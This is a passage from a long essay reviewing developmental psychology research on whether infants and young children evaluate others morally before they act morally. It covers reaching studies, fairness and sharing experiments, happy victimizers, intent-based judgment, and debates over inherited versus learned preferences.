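Amanda Woodward introduced the usual test of this understanding in 1998. Infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions, and the hand reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. An infant who looks longer when the hand reaches for the other toy seems to have taken the earlier reaches as aimed at a particular toy. Six-month-olds look longer in that case, but in early studies three-month-olds did not.

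Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that picked up Velcro-covered toys on contact. Half of the infants played with the mittens for 200 seconds before watching a person reach for one of two toys, and the other half played afterward. Only those who had already played looked longer when the person then reached for the other toy. Two later studies by Gerson and Woodward found the same effect, but not in infants who had only watched someone else handle the toys. But the effect disappeared when the person reached for toys that the infant had not used in training.

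Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first mittens experiment. They found little firm evidence that the training improves infants' own reaching, which was its original purpose, but judged its effect on how infants see other people's actions to be consistent across six independent studies. In one of those six, Liu, Brooks and Spelke trained no infants, and their results served only as a comparison for an earlier mittens study, so five of the six tested the training.

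The reaching effect did not appear in a later, stronger test. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of mittens training (about 90 minutes in total), two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training. Infants in all three groups reached more at the end than at the start, and the training made no difference. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* reports a further problem from an earlier study, in which only infants whose mittens did *not* stick ended up reaching significantly more than untrained infants.

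This doesn't refute the effect on perception, since a few minutes of getting hold of toys could teach an infant what reaching is for without making it better at reaching. The Swedish team also tested its infants' social perception, but left those results for a later report. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) point out in *Exploring infant action processing* that active experience gives infants extra information about causes and regularities. Even if the effect is real, it may come from this information rather than from moving the arm.

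### Understanding a reach before being able to reach

In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested whether three-month-olds need any training. They showed 152 infants films of a person reaching over a barrier toward a ball. The barrier then disappeared, and the person either reached straight for the ball or took the same high, curved path, which now wasted effort.

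When the person picked up the ball with a gloved hand, infants looked about equally at the two reaches. When the ball lit up as soon as the hand touched it, they looked longer at the wasteful reach (15.4 seconds, against 12.4 for the direct one). Other infants saw the same curved reaches, but with the barrier out of the way from the start. They looked slightly longer at the direct reach, so infants do not simply like curved movements. The preference for the wasteful reach also disappeared if the hand stopped two centimeters short and the ball lit up half a second later. Liu and colleagues then preregistered a repeat of the two main conditions with 52 new infants and found the same pattern. Infants looked at the wasteful reach for 12.2 seconds and the direct one for 7.8 when the hand touched the ball, but their looking times did not reliably differ when it stopped short.

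Before they could pick things up themselves, these infants seem to have understood something about why people reach as they do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the infants may simply have noticed that the barrier was missing from a familiar path, without expecting anyone to save effort. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) report that untrained three-month-olds who saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was inferred that the object was the goal. Infants who saw the person reach to the same place, whatever was there, inferred that the place was the goal. They made neither inference when the person moved passively.

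*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) combined the original data from eight papers on such young infants, with 650 infants in total. What the infants saw, especially whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether the person's goal was clear, mattered more than whether they had trained with mittens. In the best-fitting statistical model of goal understanding, clear evidence of the goal increased the extra time infants looked at a changed goal by about 3.4 seconds (90% interval 0.6 to 6.5), and mittens training increased it by about 1.0 second (−1.0 to 3.1).

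The comparison is less decisive than those figures suggest. The intervals overlap widely, and in a more complex model they all include zero. According to Liu and Almeida's supplement, only 60 of the 386 infants in the goal analysis saw clear evidence of the goal, and 48 of those 60 came from experiments by Woo, Liu and Spelke. The data from Sommerville, Woodward and Needham's original experiment are missing. Of the 84 trained infants, 30 were in the condition with unfamiliar toys, where training was already known not to help, and including them probably lowered the estimate for training. The analysis makes it unlikely that infants *need* to reach before they can understand reaching, but practice may still help them.

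"Prereaching" is also a loose description of three-month-olds. At about 15 and a half weeks, close to the average age of Liu and colleagues' infants, the Swedish infants reached for an object and touched it on about four trials out of eight, but they rarely managed to hold it. Three-month-olds have therefore had some experience reaching for objects, and any understanding they show of other people's reaches comes before skilled grasping but not before the first attempts at it. That understanding is also about what people will do, and it doesn't show whether the infants think a direct reach is better than a wasteful one.

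### Sharing and expecting fair shares

Studies of fairness allow a closer comparison of judging and acting, because researchers can measure both in the same child. Schmidt and Sommerville's 15-month-olds looked longer at unequal divisions than at equal ones (10.6 seconds against 8.1), but not when the picture showed no people. The infants then chose one of two toys, received the other as well, and met a stranger who asked for one. Of 38 infants, 12 gave away the toy they had chosen, 14 gave the other toy and 12 gave nothing.

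The two results were closely related. Eleven of the 12 infants who gave up their preferred toy had looked longer at the unequal division, compared with 2 of the 14 who gave the other toy. Infants who gave nothing showed no clear pattern, and many seemed wary of the stranger. Schmidt and Sommerville conclude that concern for fairness and willingness to share develop together.

This association is hard to interpret. If the less generous infants lacked a sense of fairness, they should have looked about equally long at the two divisions, but 12 of the 14 looked longer at the *equal* one. Temperament could also explain part of the result, because an infant who tires quickly of familiar things might both hand over the toy it had held longest and look longest at whatever was surprising. Each infant took both tests on the same day, so the study cannot show which ability came first.

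*Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* reports that Ziv and Sommerville (2017) found no expectation of fairness in infants at 6 or 9 months, and that another team found one at 10 months. Around the age when the expectation emerged, infants who had begun to share in everyday life were more likely to have it. This suggests that acting might come first, with infants learning what a fair share is by giving and receiving. But Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues found that four-month-olds, who do not yet share, already expected two cookies to be split equally. If that result holds up, the expectation cannot begin with sharing, though sharing may help infants apply it to harder cases, such as dividing four crackers.

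### The two timetables side by side

The table compares the earliest reported evaluations and actions. Both columns start at birth, and after that the order depends heavily on which results one trusts. Infants' preferences for helpers appear well before their own helping, but the findings of such early preferences have replicated poorly or come from one laboratory. The evidence for the actions is mostly secure, partly because it is easy to see a baby reach or hand over a pen. Several entries under evaluation are expectations, which count as evaluation only in a weak sense. The ages are also not strictly comparable, because researchers date judgments and actions by different standards.

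| Age | Evaluating | How well it has replicated | Acting | How well it has replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Preferring the mother's voice | Well with long recordings, not with a single word | Changing how they suck to hear it | The same experiments |
| First week | Looking longer at helping than at hindering | Repeated once by the same team, at one hospital | Sucking for milk | Not in dispute |
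| 2 to 4 months | Looking less at a Hinderer (3 months) | Small samples from one laboratory | Kicking to move a mobile | Often in homes, less reliably in laboratories |
| 3 to 4 months | Expecting people to reach directly | Repeated by the same laboratory | Swatting at objects and sometimes touching them | Not in dispute |
| 4 to 6 months | Choosing a Helper by hand | Not found in the largest study | Reaching for objects | Not in dispute |
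| 4 to 9 months | Expecting two cookies to go to two puppets | One laboratory | Turning the hand in advance to fit an object (7 to 8 months) | Found by two teams |
| 10 to 12 months | Expecting equal shares in harder cases | Several laboratories | Handing an adult a dropped object | Well, though individual infants are inconsistent |
| 12 to 18 months | Choosing a fair character over an unfair one | Two laboratories, using different tests | Helping an unfamiliar adult | Well for objects out of reach |
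| 19 to 24 months | Expecting rewards to match work | One laboratory | Choosing an action to get a result not in view | Few studies |

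## Children who judge well and act otherwise

From about age three, children can answer questions about right and wrong, so researchers no longer have to infer a judgment from a reach or a look, and can compare what children say with what they do. Many young children state a rule correctly and then break it. This suggests that the ability to judge develops before the ability to act only if the children break the rule because they are unable to follow it.

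### Rules that hold without permission

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues, among them Judith Smetana, devised the standard test of whether children see moral rules as more than orders from adults. An interviewer describes a child breaking a rule and asks whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies have used this approach. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents permit it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. These answers are much closer to a sense of obligation than anything in the infant studies.

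However, *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* notes that 3-year-olds also judge moral violations to be more serious than conventional ones. A child could therefore pass the test by believing only that serious offenses stay wrong whatever the teacher says.

*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also raises a cultural objection, disputing Turiel's view that people everywhere sort acts into the same domains. Abortion, for example, is a private choice to some people and a moral transgression to others. This is a good argument about contested acts, but it hardly affects the results on hitting. A 2026 study of Turkish preschoolers, *Emotion regulation and moral and social rule awareness in early childhood*, cautions that researchers developed and validated the distinction between domains mainly in Western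 samples.

Children also object when others break rules. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught 2- and 3-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and played it wrongly. Children of both ages protested or corrected the puppet more than when the same action was not a mistake, and the 3-year-olds did so more explicitly. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* adds that children of about three protest even when the violation does not affect them, and talk about how "we" do things. But a child gives up very little by protesting, and can correct a puppet's mistake at a game without thinking the puppet has behaved badly.

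Children of this age sometimes put a norm before their own wishes. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. After the children had picked the items they liked, another person recommended different ones. The children gave up their own choice more often when the person presented the recommendation as a norm rather than a personal preference, even if that person was another child. Switching to a different item is a smaller sacrifice than giving away stickers, though.

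### Saying half and giving less

In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave four scented stickers to each of 102 children aged 3 to 8 at the Boston Museum of Science. Fifty-eight of the children could put any number of their stickers in an envelope for a child who would visit later. They then saw an envelope supposedly left for them by an earlier visitor, and said how many stickers that child should have shared. The other 44 said how many they themselves should share, and guessed how many an earlier visitor had left them. In a second study, 59 new children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance. The table gives the average answers, out of four stickers.

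| Age | Said they should share | Predicted they would share | Actually shared | Said another child should share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 2.35 |
| 7 to 8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 1.90 |

At every age, children thought that they and others should share about half of their stickers, but only the 7- and 8-year-olds came close to doing so. The 3- and 4-year-olds guessed that the other child had left them an average of 2.82 of the four stickers, so it seems unlikely that the younger children kept stickers because they expected others to be selfish.

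The figures for what children should share, would share and did share come from different children, and only 11 of the children who actually shared were 3 or 4. We can compare a child's own words and conduct only by using what that child said another child should share. Seven of 10 of the youngest children, 15 of 26 of the 5- and 6-year-olds, and 5 of 21 of the oldest gave less than they thought the other child should. But these children stood to gain from a high answer, and some of the youngest explained theirs by saying they wanted stickers. The gap between what children said another should give and what they gave themselves narrows with age, but about 30% of that narrowing comes from the oldest children asking for less than the youngest did.

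Smith and colleagues therefore have good evidence that young children share less than they say they should. Their evidence that this gap closes by age 8 is weaker, because the gap did not change significantly with age (p = 0.11). The early gap also appears outside Boston. They cite a study of seven cultures. In most of them, children as young as three divided things equally between two dolls but kept more for themselves when they were one of the recipients. How much older children share may depend more on where they grow up. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that differences between societies in children's generosity begin to grow at around ages 7 to 10.

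This gap between judgment and action is poor evidence that judging develops before acting, because every child in the study could put a sticker in an envelope. A child who wants to keep four stickers and keeps them has done what they chose to do. The conflict is between two of the child's evaluations, that keeping half would be fair and that keeping four would be nicer.

### Is it a failure of self-control?

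The gap between children's judgment and their behavior would be better evidence about ability if young children wanted to be fair but could not resist temptation. Scientific American's *Young Brains Lack Skills for Sharing* interpreted a brain study by Nikolaus Steinbeis and colleagues this way, saying that a child who won't share probably "knows he is doing wrong but cannot help it".

The 3- and 4-year-olds expected to give away only about one sticker, which suggests that temptation did not overcome them only at the last moment. If it had, they should have predicted a fair split. But they may have foreseen that they would give in, as dieters often do.

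Smith and colleagues also measured self-control directly. In one task, children had to say "night" when they saw a sun and "day" when they saw a moon. In another, they had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Children who did better on the first task shared somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26), but this was largely because older children both scored higher and shared more. After controlling for age, the standardized effect was 0.05, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.34, so a moderate effect is still possible. The dragon task was too easy to reveal much, with an average score of 11 out of 12. Smith and colleagues add that children could keep every sticker by sitting still, so the sharing task didn't require them to hold back a movement.

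Experiments that change how much children think about self-control have produced larger effects. In *Enhancing behavioral control increases sharing in children* (2017), Steinbeis and Over played 120 German children aged 6 to 9 a story about a hungry child whose grandmother has baked cakes for later. In one version the child stays in the kitchen and resists the cakes, and in the other the child goes out to the garden. Children who heard about the child resisting then shared more of their seven poker chips (p = 0.02), although the two groups gave similar answers about which divisions were fair. The published averages are puzzling because they imply that children gave away well over half their chips, 5.1 after one story and 4.5 after the other. The children's idea of fairness was also loose, since 88% called a six-to-one division fair.

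Lee and Song (2022), in *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, used a similar story about candy with 64 Korean children aged 3 and 4. Those who heard about a child resisting the candy shared 3.0 of seven stickers on average, compared with 1.8 for the others. With 32 children in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 stickers. Half of the children were told to share as many stickers as they should and half as many as they wanted, but both halves shared 2.4 on average. Being told to share as many as they should had increased sharing among the older German children. Lee and Song also describe an experiment in which 6- to 9-year-olds shared less after a tiring task that required them to hold back responses.

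If these effects come from self-control itself, training self-control should make children share more. Ganesan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains*, a randomized trial with 235 children aged 6 to 13. For eight weeks, half of the children played games that trained them to stop a response, while the others played nearly identical games that trained speed. The first group's success rate at stopping rose from 56% to 62%. But their average offer in a sharing game rose only from 2.00 coins to 2.13, while the other group's rose from 1.77 to 1.80. The Bayes factor was about 5 in favor of no effect.

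Steinbeis worked on this trial too, so the different results do not simply reflect rival laboratories. The children got only slightly better at stopping, and a bigger gain might have changed how they shared. Still, the trial is better evidence about ability than the stories are. Steinbeis and Over themselves doubt that hearing a story increases a child's capacity for self-control. It may remind children of how good children behave, and many findings from adult experiments with such subtle reminders have failed to replicate. I think motive explains more of the gap than ability does. Smith and colleagues take the same view, arguing that children give the norm more weight as they get older.

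They base this partly on the children's explanations. After choosing how much to share, 3- and 4-year-olds mentioned fairness or kindness in 20% of their classifiable explanations, compared with 81% for 7- and 8-year-olds. But a child who has just kept everything can hardly give fairness as the reason. In their statistical model, the explanations predicted sharing almost perfectly, which suggests the children were largely describing what they had just done.

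### Happy victimizers

Young children also often expect a wrongdoer to feel good. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the 1988 experiments by Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian that established this. In the first, children aged 4, 6 and 8 heard a story about a child who was tempted to take another's sweets. The experimenter checked that the children knew this was not allowed, told some of them that the child in the story took the sweets, and asked how that child felt.

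Their later review, *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* (Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, 2020), reports that 74% of the 4-year-olds, 40% of the 6-year-olds and 10% of the 8-year-olds expected the wrongdoer to feel good. Young children did understand sympathy, because they expected a bystander who saw someone get hurt to feel bad. But when predicting the wrongdoer's feelings, they seemed to consider only whether that child had got what it wanted.

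A review by Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol (2008) found the difference between younger and older children in numerous studies, but its size depends on how researchers ask. In *The multifaceted phenomenon of 'happy victimizers'*, Keller, Lourenço and colleagues (2003) told 64 Portuguese and 59 German children, aged 5 to 6 or 8 to 9, about a stolen chocolate bar and a broken promise. The children judged the acts wrong in 97% of their answers. They expected the wrongdoer to feel bad in 48% of cases, but said they would feel bad in the wrongdoer's place in 76%. Among the older children, the figures were about 50% and 85%.

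Keller and colleagues also asked the children whether the wrongdoer's feeling was right. The younger German children said that the wrongdoer felt happy in 61% of cases, and in all of those cases they said the feeling was wrong. The younger Portuguese children called the happy feeling right more often than not, but the researchers often had to rephrase this question for them, and all of the Portuguese children called the wrongdoer a bad person. A child can therefore predict that a thief will feel happy and still disapprove of the thief.

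Children who predict that a wrongdoer will feel good may even be right. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite experiments in which people expected to feel guilty after cheating, but those who cheated felt better than those who did not. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian discuss a study of 271 business students in which 31% to 49%, depending on the situation, chose to break a moral rule and expected to feel good about it. The pattern therefore does not always disappear with age, but the students' results are hard to compare with the children's because the researchers did not check whether the students accepted the rule.

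*When Being Bad Feels Good* describes a meta-analysis of 42 studies with over 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, in which the feelings people expected after wrongdoing were related to their antisocial behavior. According to Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, the link was moderate for antisocial behavior and small for kind behavior, and it did not change with age. Nunner-Winkler's explanation is that children first learn moral rules and only later come to care about following them. Knowing a rule and caring about it are two kinds of evaluation, so her account is mainly about the order in which they develop.

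### From outcome to intention

Children's moral judgments keep changing for years after age three, although the studies of sharing may give the impression that judgment is complete by then and only conduct still has to develop. Piaget told children about one child who meant well and accidentally broke 15 cups, and another who was misbehaving and accidentally broke one. According to *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, 6- and 7-year-olds thought the first child was naughtier, while older children thought the second was.

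Later studies found the change at younger ages. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) found that children come to rely more on intention between the ages of 4 and 8, first in judging who is naughty and later in judging who deserves punishment. Cushman and colleagues argue that children's moral concepts change, and that better self-control and understanding of other minds do not fully explain the shift.

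Part of the shift comes from how the questions are worded. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) dispute the view that young children judge mainly by outcomes. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes a replication in which preschoolers went by the outcome, as in the original study, when asked whether it was okay for Anne to hit an animal. When asked whether Anne was good, bad or just okay, they were more likely to take into account that she had hit it by accident. The first question is ambiguous, since even someone who doesn't blame Anne might say that hitting animals is not okay.

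The order of information in a story may also affect children's judgments. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* notes that Piaget always gave the intention before the outcome, so young children may have judged by what they heard last. In another study, 3-year-olds tended to judge by the first bad thing they heard, whether it was an intention or an outcome. Both findings suggest that young children have trouble combining two pieces of information, which would make them seem less interested in intentions than they are.

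*Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* used puppets and simpler questions. Over two rounds, 49 children aged 3 and 4 said the puppet with good intentions was nicer 1.7 times on average, where guessing would give 1.0. They said the puppet with bad intentions should get in trouble equally often. But when asked which puppet they liked, they picked the well-meaning one only 1.2 times. If liking is a weaker guide to moral judgment than answers to direct questions, infants' choices between puppets may also be a poor guide to it, because those choices can show only liking.

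These findings narrow but do not remove the gap between 10-month-olds, who seem to take a puppet's intentions into account, and much older children who seemed not to. Even with the better question, Anne's intention did not always outweigh what happened to the animal, and 3-year-olds often struggled to explain their choices. When asked why a puppet should get in trouble, only 39% of them mentioned what it had done or tried to do, compared with 79% of 4-year-olds.

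### Practicing rules before understanding them

Piaget thought that children practice rules before they can think about them, the reverse of Millidge's order. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he asked Swiss boys to teach him to play marbles, then questioned them about where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. By 7 or 8, the boys were trying to play by common rules. But until about 10, they tended to say that the rules came from adults and that no one could change them. Later, they described the rules as agreements among the players.

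Piaget may have placed this understanding at too late an age. His questions were abstract, and Turiel's preschoolers already accept that some rules can change. But they accept a change when the teacher allows it, which still treats the rule as an adult's, so they may not yet understand that players can make rules for themselves.

Children also seem to feel guilt before they understand it. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian cite evidence that 2-year-olds show guilt and that it affects how they treat others, years before most children expect a wrongdoer to feel it. Toddlers likewise help others before they can say why helping is good. In these cases the practical ability is simpler and comes before the reflective one. The easier ability also came first in the sharing studies, but there it was judgment: children could state the norm before they followed it, and following it required them to give something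 up.

### Does early judgment predict later conduct?

If early judgments guide later conduct, children who judge well should behave better later. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian describe a German study that began with about 200 children aged 3 and 4 and followed them to age 23. At 7, children who expected a wrongdoer to feel good and were not shy behaved more selfishly in a sharing task. The feelings participants expected in adolescence predicted antisocial behavior at 23, but those they expected in childhood did not. Moral motivation at 9, measured by these expected feelings, was slightly negatively correlated with moral motivation at 18 (−0.21). The researchers used a broader measure at 18, which may explain part of this. Early self-control may be a better guide to later sharing. Lee and Song cite a study in which parents' ratings of their children's self-control at age 2 were related to how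 much the children shared at 5.

Even if the hill test measures something real, an infant's single choice would be a poor predictor of later behavior. Suppose that 64% of infants choose the Helper because some always prefer it and the rest pick at random. Then only 28% have the preference, and more than half of those who choose the Helper do so by luck. A study comparing infants' single choices with their behavior at age four would therefore need a large sample, or several choices from each infant, to detect even a strong link.

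## Are early preferences inherited or learned?

A preference that appears early in infants isn't necessarily easy to learn, because infants may inherit it. People who cite infants as evidence about other minds tend to assume otherwise. A foal stands within an hour or two of birth because it inherits nerves, muscles and reflexes that natural selection shaped over millions of years, yet engineers needed decades to build robots that walk well on four legs. If infants inherit a preference for helpers in the same way, its early appearance isn't evidence of how easily a mind with a different history would come to value help. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point about human social drives in general. If infants instead learn the preference from a few months of ordinary life, then at least one kind of learner can pick up a simple social value quickly. Both possibilities assume that the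 preference exists, which *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* gives reason to doubt.

The age at which a trait appears is a poor guide to whether it is inherited or learned. Newborns prefer their mother's voice, but they probably learned this preference in the womb. Puberty isn't learned, even though it arrives more than a decade after birth.

### The case for inheritance

Hamlin argues that unrelated people can cooperate only if they are willing to help others even when it leaves them worse off, able to identify and dislike those who don't help, and ready to punish cheats or support their punishment. Humans cooperate with non-relatives more than other species do, so she expects them to have evolved all three tendencies. She finds signs of each in children under two.

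In *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022) describe a "moral core" of primitive abilities to understand and evaluate acts such as helping and harming, which children build on through teaching and reflection. This is a more modest proposal than the title suggests. They also admit that knowing why a moral sense evolved doesn't establish when it appears in children. Very young children have little use for a moral sense as long as their caregivers have one. But in many societies people other than the parents help to look after babies, so even an infant might gain from telling who is likely to cooperate.

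The main evidence that early preferences are inherited is how young the infants are. Six-month-olds are too old to show this, as Woo and colleagues acknowledge, because they have already failed to reach things, been helped or obstructed, and felt pleased or upset about it. They could extend those feelings to strangers on a stage. Three-month-olds have had less of this experience, and the newborns that Geraci and colleagues tested in Catania were at most a week old. If researchers at other hospitals replicate the newborn result, babies are very unlikely to have learned the preference from everyday help, since they would have to generalize from a few dozen feeds to grey balls on a slope. But the newborns might have inherited something much simpler than a liking for help, such as a tendency to watch things that move together.

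Some preferences also seem to go beyond anything the infants could have seen. By 5 months, according to Hamlin, infants prefer a puppet that harms a Hinderer to one that helps it. Most of the infants in that experiment were first-born children, who had presumably never watched anyone punish a wrongdoer or been taught to approve of it. This is a better argument for inheritance than age alone, because it compares what infants prefer with what they have had a chance to observe. The argument is weaker if, as Hamlin suspects, infants are just siding with the enemy of an enemy. They could do that with a dislike of the Hinderer and a simple rule about allies, without any idea of punishment.

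Looking times are a problem for the simplest learning account, in which babies learn from how often things happen. Caregivers presumably help babies far more often than they hinder them, so babies should find hindering surprising and look longer at it. But Woo and colleagues report that infants looked about equally long after helping and hindering in the hill, box and ball shows. The infants apparently preferred helpers without expecting the characters to help. Equal looking is inconclusive, though, and 17-month-olds did expect help in an experiment that made the character's goal clearer.

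The order is reversed for fairness. Infants expect equal shares in their first year, but most of the evidence that they prefer fair people comes from their second year. Woo and colleagues suggest that the moral core may treat fairness differently from help and harm. They may be right, but a theory that fits either order doesn't predict whether expectation or preference comes first. A learning theorist could also explain the difference, because babies receive help from birth but start dividing food with other children much later.

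### The case for everyday interaction

In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, Dahl and Killen reject the choice between innate and learned because genes and environment both contribute to every step of development. Nativists sometimes define an innate trait as one that develops without relevant experience, but almost any social contact is relevant to morality. Adults feed babies and respond to their crying from the first day, and babies cannot survive without this care, so researchers cannot test infants who have had no relevant experience.

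This is a sound objection to that definition, but it doesn't settle how much experience of a particular kind an infant needs and what the infant brings to it, which is the question that matters for other minds. Two traits can both depend on genes and environment even if one takes ten examples to develop and the other ten thousand.

Dahl and Killen argue that children construct morality by interpreting what happens between them and other people, and that they sometimes reject what their parents tell them. Jeremy Carpendale, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, also traces morality to everyday exchanges between infants and caregivers, and suggests that toddlers who "help" may mainly be interested in what the adult is doing. Turiel and Smetana's social domain theory gives a similar account of older children. As Rottman and Young (2015) describe it, children notice that hurting someone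 has different kinds of consequences from breaking a convention, and so form separate categories for the two. Rottman and Young doubt that the theory fully explains how moral thought begins.

The best evidence for gradual construction is infants' own behavior. At around one year, they help with laundry and put toys away, but they also start to hit and kick more, sometimes with no visible anger. A commentary on the website Monograph Matters argues that neither helping nor hitting is at first guided by a stable concern for others. We might expect an infant with a working moral core to hit less. Nativists can reply that the core covers judgments of other people, and that a one-year-old's own conduct lags behind. But they would then be assuming the gap between judging and acting that the infant studies are supposed to demonstrate.

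Caregivers also affect how much infants help. *Better Language — Faster Helper* describes a laboratory experiment in which encouragement and praise made one-year-olds more helpful. Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, followed 273 infants: 49 in rural Uganda, 162 in urban Uganda and 62 in the United Kingdom. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother had three minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box without touching the objects herself. The researchers also tested whether the infants would hand an experimenter something out of reach, at 16 and 22 months.

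Ugandan mothers were more assertive than British mothers, and infants with more assertive mothers helped more, both when asked and spontaneously. Ugandan infants helped more often without being asked, but British infants, whose mothers were less assertive, helped more often on request. Something besides assertiveness must therefore differ between the sites. Within a site, a mother may also become more assertive because her child usually complies.

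*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, the report of a long-term study of children, presents evidence that a preference for helping may be inherited. Most 18-month-olds in Warneken and Tomasello's experiments helped at least once without praise or reward, and rewarding toddlers made them less helpful afterward. Toddlers therefore seem to want to help before anyone rewards them for it, even if their mothers influence how often they help.

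All of this evidence is about the act of helping, so it gives little indication of whether infants learn to *prefer* helpers. Nobody appears to have recorded how often babies receive or witness help and then tested whether those who do so more often prefer helpers more strongly. Woo and colleagues call for such research because, if infants learn the preference, differences in experience should lead to differences in preference.

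The newest critique, *A sociomoral quarrel* (Ruffman and Kong, 2026), reviews tests of empathy, fairness, aggression and helping, and concludes that none clearly shows a moral core in infancy. Ruffman and Kong date the first moral insight to about 18 to 24 months, when children recognize themselves as separate from others and can therefore understand that someone else is sad. Most infants begin to help at around 12 months, so on this view moral judgment comes after the first helpful acts.

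### Parents' values and infants' brains

If infants learn to evaluate others from their parents, their evaluations should vary with their parents' values. Jean Decety and Jason Cowell looked for such a link in the 2015 study in which toddlers showed no preference for the Helper. They asked the parents how much injustice bothered them, and found that their answers were related to how differently the toddlers' brains responded to helping and hindering.

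A link between parents and children could arise because children learn from their parents or because they inherit their parents' temperament. The EEG results came from 25 children, and in a group that small a simple correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a link therefore tend to exaggerate it. The children were also at least a year old, so their results can't show what shapes the preferences of three-month-olds. A study of adopted infants could separate the two explanations by testing whether their responses correlate with the values of the parents who raise them.

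*Neural computations in children’s third-party interventions* discusses how older children might learn from their parents. When a child hurts someone, parents often use a stern voice and explain how the act affects the other person, more than they do when a child breaks a convention. A child who then objects to a new kind of harm must have understood something about the rule, because there is no parent there to copy. A four-year-old could plausibly learn about harm this way, but a five-month-old cannot follow the explanation.

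Differences between children that persist as they grow are just as hard to interpret. Woo and colleagues describe a study in which Tan and others tested children as infants and again at four. Caregivers reported fewer callous and unemotional traits at four in the children who had been more likely to prefer helpful characters as infants. The infants' choices did not predict more general measures of social functioning. The result suggests that the tests measured something real, which is useful to know because a single reach is so unreliable. But children keep their genes and usually their home, so this continuity cannot show which of the two is responsible.

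### A model that learns by association

Computer models can test whether a proposed kind of learning is enough to produce the infants' choices. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that research on moral learning needs to overcome a bias toward nativism and should first give general processes such as reinforcement learning a fair test. *Moral masters or moral apprentices* (Benton and Lapan, 2022) tests learning by association with a connectionist network, a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections.

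On their account, infants watch people interact and learn which kinds of behavior tend to lead to more interaction. They prefer the Helper because they expect it to be more likely than the Hinderer to interact with *them*. They base this expectation on how the characters move. The Helper moves with the Climber and in the same direction, as people playing together often do, while the Hinderer moves against it. The infant doesn't need to know what the Climber wants or have a built-in concept of help.

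A much smaller network than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. One input unit is always active, a second is active only when a character moves with another, and a third only when it moves against another. The output *y*, the sum of the strengths of the active connections, is the network's estimate of how likely the interaction is to continue. After each scene, the strength *w* of every active connection changes by the same kind of rule that can explain how infants learn to kick at a mobile:

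*w* becomes *w* + *α*(*t* − *y*),

where *t* is 1 if the interaction continued and 0 if it stopped, and *α* is again the speed of learning. Suppose that in the infant's home, interactions continue 80% of the time after people move together, 40% of the time after they move against each other, and 60% of the time otherwise. The network's estimates will settle near those figures. At the hill test, it will then rate the Helper at about 0.8, a neutral character at 0.6 and the Hinderer at 0.4, the same order as in the infants' choices in 2007.

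Woo and colleagues cite independent evidence that infants care about such cues. In experiments by Powell and Spelke, infants preferred characters that imitated others, including characters that copied a movement up a hill. Benton (2023) makes a similar case about an older finding, that infants expect an object to move only after another object touches it, but don't expect this of people. Benton's model suggests that infants could learn the difference through association alone.

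The account explains other shows less well. An adult who divides toys equally doesn't move in step with anyone, and neither does a bystander who steps between an attacker and a victim. The show with two doors is the hardest to explain this way, because both onlookers make the same movement but 10-month-olds favor the one who knowingly helps. In the experiment by Woo and Elizabeth Spelke in which the toys switched boxes, 8-month-olds preferred the character that opened the original box, while 15-month-olds preferred the one that opened the box where the toy now was. Both ages saw the same movements, so the movements cannot explain why the preference changed.

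A larger network with other inputs, such as who was present when the puppet chose a toy, might learn to reproduce these results too. Its designers would have to show that infants receive enough examples of that kind. We also don't know whether infants receive enough examples for the simple version, because the 80% and 40% above are guesses and researchers have not yet measured the real figures in infants' homes.

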